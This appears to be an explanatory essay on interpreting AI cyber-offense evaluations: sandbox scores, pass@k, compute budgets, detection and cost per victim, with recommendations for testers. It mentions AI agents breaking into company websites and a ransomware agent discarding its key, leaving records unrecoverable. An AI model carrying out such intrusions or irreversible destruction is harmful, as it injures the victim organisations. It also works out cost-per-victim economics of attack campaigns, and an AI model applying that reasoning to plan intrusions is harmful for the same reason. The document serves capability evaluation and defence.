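
Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 6 times out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is better at this than Mythos Preview. AISI judged the two similar.

For nearly all of these results, AISI repeats the warning it gave with the first, that the ranges have no active defenders and that triggering an alert carries no penalty. In the tests of Opus 5, the ranges recorded detections but nobody acted on them. In every range except Zero Energy, the designers also deliberately built in a route to the goal.

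This warning matters a great deal to a spy trying to break into one well-guarded ministry. It matters less to a mass attacker, who looks for small, weakly defended networks that nobody is monitoring. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least networks of that kind on its own.

Zero Energy lacked some defences that a real network might have. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the network had no patches from September 2026 or later. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the range may be more secure than many real company networks.

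### What a larger budget buys

A score also depends on how long the testers let the agent run. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on its first two ranges and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. AISI warns in *More compute, more capability* that a single score doesn't show how much computing the agent could use. With more computing, success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

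A spy with one valuable target would pay for the larger budget. If success is worth $2 million, raising its chance by one percentage point is worth $20,000, far more than any of these runs cost. The upper limit of what a model can do matters more to this attacker, but AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post).

A mass attacker cares about successes per dollar. If spending ten times as much on one victim only modestly improves the chance of success, it is usually better to try ten victims. The cheapest adequate model may also be a better choice than the strongest one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a DeepSeek agent that succeeded 1.4% of the time would cost no more per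 success than an Opus agent that always succeeded.

A low score on The Last Ones, a 32-step network takeover, doesn't rule out a profitable campaign of shorter attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro would probably score below 1.4% on it, and didn't get as far as an older, weaker Anthropic model. But the NorForge hacker's agents apparently used a cheap DeepSeek model to break into more than 100 companies' websites.

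### Thirty-six puzzles for high school students

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, showed in May 2025 how much an attacker can gain from a small budget when failed attempts have no consequences. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a weak model by today's standards, on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high school students. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. With one try per puzzle and up to 20 rounds of actions per try, it solved 58% on average.

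Wei and colleagues then imagined an attacker with eight hours of computing on an H100, a chip for running AI models, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could make more tries, let each try run longer or have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. It could also prepare in advance by training the model on its own successful attempts or having it redesign the agent's working method. Within the budget, the score rose by more than 40%, which would take it from 58% to at least 81%, or from about 21 puzzles to about 29. Rewriting the instructions helped most.

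Some of this gain comes from counting differently. The 58% is a pass@1 score, which measures success on a single try, while the improved score counts a puzzle as solved if any of several tries works. A second try would raise the score to 82% if every puzzle had the same 58% chance on each try, but extra tries would add nothing if the agent always solved the same 58% of the puzzles and never solved the rest. Wei and colleagues' agent was between these two cases, since more tries kept helping but by less each time.

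An attacker can't retry if the first attempt permanently changes the target, which is why Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in stateful environments. The attacker can still prepare on other systems beforehand, but training a model or redesigning an agent takes more compute than retrying. A $36 budget therefore helps the attacker much less against such a target.

Assuming that an attacker gets only one try is often too strict for real networks, though. The Cairn agents at the East Asian university made more than 30,000 wrong password guesses and still got in through another program. The right value of *k* depends on what the defenders do, and testers can't learn that from a range that has no defenders.

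### When other victims count as extra tries

Wei and colleagues also accept "multiple duplicates" of a target as a substitute for a reset, which puts password guessing in both their stateful and non-stateful categories. A login page that locks accounts is stateful, but they give QakBot, a malicious program that guesses passwords on network services, as a non-stateful example. This is presumably because QakBot can start again on another target. The same reasoning applies well to the firewalls in the FortiGate campaign.

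However, victims that run the same product can differ. For example, the n8n servers that the DeepSeek agent checked ran different versions. Repeating an attack on more servers helps if the agent failed through bad luck, such as choosing the wrong command, but not if it failed because every server required a login.

A sandbox score also carries over to a mass campaign only if the attacker's failures are independent of each other. One patch can protect a thousand identical servers, and the more alike the victims are, the more likely an attack is to fail against all of them together. The victims that most resemble a resettable sandbox are therefore also the easiest to protect all at once.

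An attacker who only wants money needs many victims of similar value, and their systems can differ. The online shops that Gambit studied had custom code, so each posed a different problem, but a card number stolen from one was as good as a card number stolen from another. For this attacker, the average success rate across all victims matters more than the chance of eventually breaking into any particular one.

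A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry can't count the others as extra tries, even if they all use identical email servers. The spy could still develop the attack by practicing on the others first, as the Cairn operator may have done with the first university, but somebody might notice the flaw before the spy reaches the intended target.

Pass@k is a poor measure of a mass campaign even when the victims are duplicates, because it measures only the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once. Suppose one agent succeeds at 1% of victims and another at 3%. Over 1,000 independent victims, both have a pass@1,000 of nearly 100%, but the first breaks into about ten and the second into about 30. Multiplying pass@1 by the number of victims gives a better estimate of how many will be breached.

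### The same 60% for two attackers

In this example, an attacker has a list of 10,000 organisations and an agent that matches the 60% the newer Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones. Of these organisations, 5% are vulnerable, meaning that the agent can get a foothold and the network is about as easy to take over as the range. The attacker escapes detection in 19% of attempts, the figure for 32 steps with a 5% risk of detection at each. The vulnerability and escape rates are both invented.

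| What the calculation includes | Expected victims among 10,000 | Chance at one organisation picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox score of 60% | 6,000 | 60% |
| Only 5% of organisations are vulnerable | 300 | 3% |
| Only 19% of attempts survive detection | 57 | 0.57% |

If the attempts are independent, the mass attacker will nearly always get between 42 and 72 victims. A spy who needs to get into one particular organisation and knows nothing about its defences has a 0.57% chance of success, about a hundredth of the sandbox score. Knowing that the organisation is vulnerable raises this to 11.4%. That is only about half of the 22% that the hypothetical targeted attacker needed to break even, though the raw score of 60% looked like more than enough. If rehearsing on a copy raised the chance of surviving detection from 19% to 60%, the spy would have a 36% chance of success, which is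 enough to go ahead.

Multiplying the 60% score by 10,000 attempts gives 6,000 victims, about a hundred times too many. The score understates the campaign only when someone treats the chance per attempt as a measure of danger. Correcting the score for detection and weak targets gives 0.57%, which sounds negligible, yet the campaign still does serious damage. If each of the 57 victims spends $20,000 on recovery, they lose $1.14 million between them.

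Even a model that usually fails in the sandbox can do harm this way. With Kimi K3's score of one in ten and the same assumptions, the campaign would have nine or ten victims.

Whether the campaign pays depends on the cost per attempt. At $5 for each of the 10,000 organisations, the attacker spends $50,000, or $877 per victim. If a five-cent scan could reliably identify the 500 vulnerable ones, the total would fall to $3,000, or $53 per victim. If each agent run cost $85, the attacker would spend $43,000 even after scanning, or about $750 per victim. The cost per victim varies more than sixteenfold across these cases, although the sandbox score and the number of break-ins are the same in all three.

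The calculation also assumes that vulnerable organisations are as likely as any others to catch an intruder. But a company that neglects its passwords probably neglects its alarms too. Suppose half of the vulnerable organisations never notice an intruder and the other half have a 10% chance of catching one at each step. About 52% of attempts then survive, and the campaign gets about 155 victims instead of 57. The spy's chance of success is either 60% or 2%, depending on which half the target belongs to.

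Real campaigns have done better than 0.57%. The NorForge hacker succeeded at about one site in twelve, or 8.3%, and CrowdStrike confirmed deep intrusions at about 4.5% of Vapor Panda's targets. To reach 8.3% with a 60% score and 19% survival, 73% of the shops would have to be vulnerable, which seems too high. More likely, breaking into a website takes far fewer steps than taking over a company network, so fewer attempts get caught. A score on The Last Ones may therefore be the wrong measure for predicting attacks on shops.

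### How the campaign can still fail

The estimate of 57 victims depends on 500 of the organisations being vulnerable. If only 0.05% were, the list would contain five vulnerable organisations, and the attacker would have a 45% chance of breaking into at least one. At $5 per organisation on the list, the campaign would cost about $88,000 per expected victim. A perfect sandbox score would raise the chance of at least one break-in only to 65%.

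But the number of soft targets partly depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, so a real network like it would not have been a soft target for that model, but it would be for the two Astra models. Results on hardened ranges are therefore relevant to mass attackers too, because each defence that stops being enough adds potential victims. Those victims cost more to attack, at least for now. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 rather than $5 because it used 73.1 million tokens.

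Shared failure can cut the total more sharply. Suppose one failed attempt in 1,000 exposes the whole campaign, and every later attempt fails. At a success rate of 0.57%, the attacker would average about six victims before that happened. Attacking only the 500 vulnerable organisations would raise the average to about 46, because there would be far fewer failures for anyone to notice. This assumes that the scan used to find them doesn't alert anyone.

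Low-value victims reduce the attacker's profit but not the number of people hurt. If only one victim in ten has anything the attacker can sell, 57 break-ins yield about six that pay. The attacker would need about $526 from each after a reliable scan, which is plausible for a shop that takes cards, and nearly $8,800 without the scan. Poor returns protect people to some extent, because an attacker who works this out in advance won't start the campaign, but they don't protect anyone from an attacker who guesses wrong. When the ransomware agent threw away its key, the records could not be recovered even by paying.

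A sandbox score can show that an agent is able to do the work in a mass campaign, but the number of victims depends at least as much on how secure other organisations are. Even a very realistic simulated company can't measure that. AISI builds its ranges with weaknesses that are common in real networks, but each weakness is always present in the range, and a mass attacker needs to know how many organisations have it.

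### What testers would need to report

For a mass campaign, the most useful figure would be the cost per success across a large and varied set of networks, including money spent on failed attempts. Testers would also have to explain how they chose the networks. Ten test ranges, each with a planted way in, can't represent 10,000 companies, most of which may have no easy way in. A random sample of real configurations, copied with permission, would be much better, though companies may not want to share them.

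Testers should report an agent's success rate across the full range of spending levels, not only at one large limit. If an agent has a 5% chance of succeeding after spending $2 and a 10% chance after $50, a mass attacker will stop at $2 per target, and a report that gives only the 10% figure would miss the more dangerous way to use the agent. Testers could publish these rates from the runs they already do.

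For a targeted intrusion, the average over many networks can be very misleading. The security company Irregular groups the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber test by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite. A spy with an Elite-level target would therefore learn almost nothing from the 38% average.

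Testers should also separate differences between targets from luck. Two agents could each succeed 30% of the time over ten networks, one because it has a 30% chance at every network and the other because it always succeeds at three and always fails at the other seven. A mass attacker who tries each network once gets the same number of victims from either agent, on average. A spy who can try one network three times has a 66% chance of success with the first agent, but extra tries don't help with the second. Telling these agents apart requires running each one several times on every network and publishing the results for each network. Liu and colleagues found that their agents' results varied a lot from run to run, so a single run per network wouldn't be enough.

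Speed also matters when someone may be hunting for the intruder. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, but their median runs took 42.6 and 15.4 hours, respectively (Help Net Security). In Lohn's model of a race against defenders who take ten hours on average, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 21% chance of finishing first, about fifteen times GPT-6 Astra's 1.4%. The difference might matter little to a mass attacker running many agents at once.

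Testers could estimate the effect of detection with little extra work, using the alerts that their ranges already record. If they published the time and severity of each alert, others could calculate how many runs would have survived a security team that responds within an hour, or one that responds only on weekdays. There should be plenty of alerts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The method is flawed because an agent that knew it could get caught might behave more quietly, and one that lost its first route might find another.

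Tests with live defenders avoid that problem if testers run the same network with and without the defenders. Scores from different tests can't be compared this way. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones 80% of the time but averaged 33.7% across nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to attacks. Anthropic reports both results, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that nobody can say how much of the gap the monitoring explains.

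A targeted attacker also has to get into the network first. AISI plans to test future versions of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside (Mathur). If an agent gets a foothold from outside in 10% of attempts and takes over the network in 60% of those, its overall success rate is 6%. A criminal may be able to skip the first step by buying access to any company where it is for sale, but a spy who needs to get into a particular ministry may not find anyone selling access to it.

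Testers could measure the failure loss most directly by not resetting the sandbox after a failed run. They would keep the changed passwords and blocked addresses in place and let the same agent try again. If it succeeds as often on the second try as on the first, the attacker lost little more than the tokens used in the failed run. If it hardly ever succeeds, one mistake ends that operation. For a mass campaign, the second try should be on a different network whose defenders have seen the alerts from the first. A drop in success would then show how much one failure hurts the attacker's chances against other targets.
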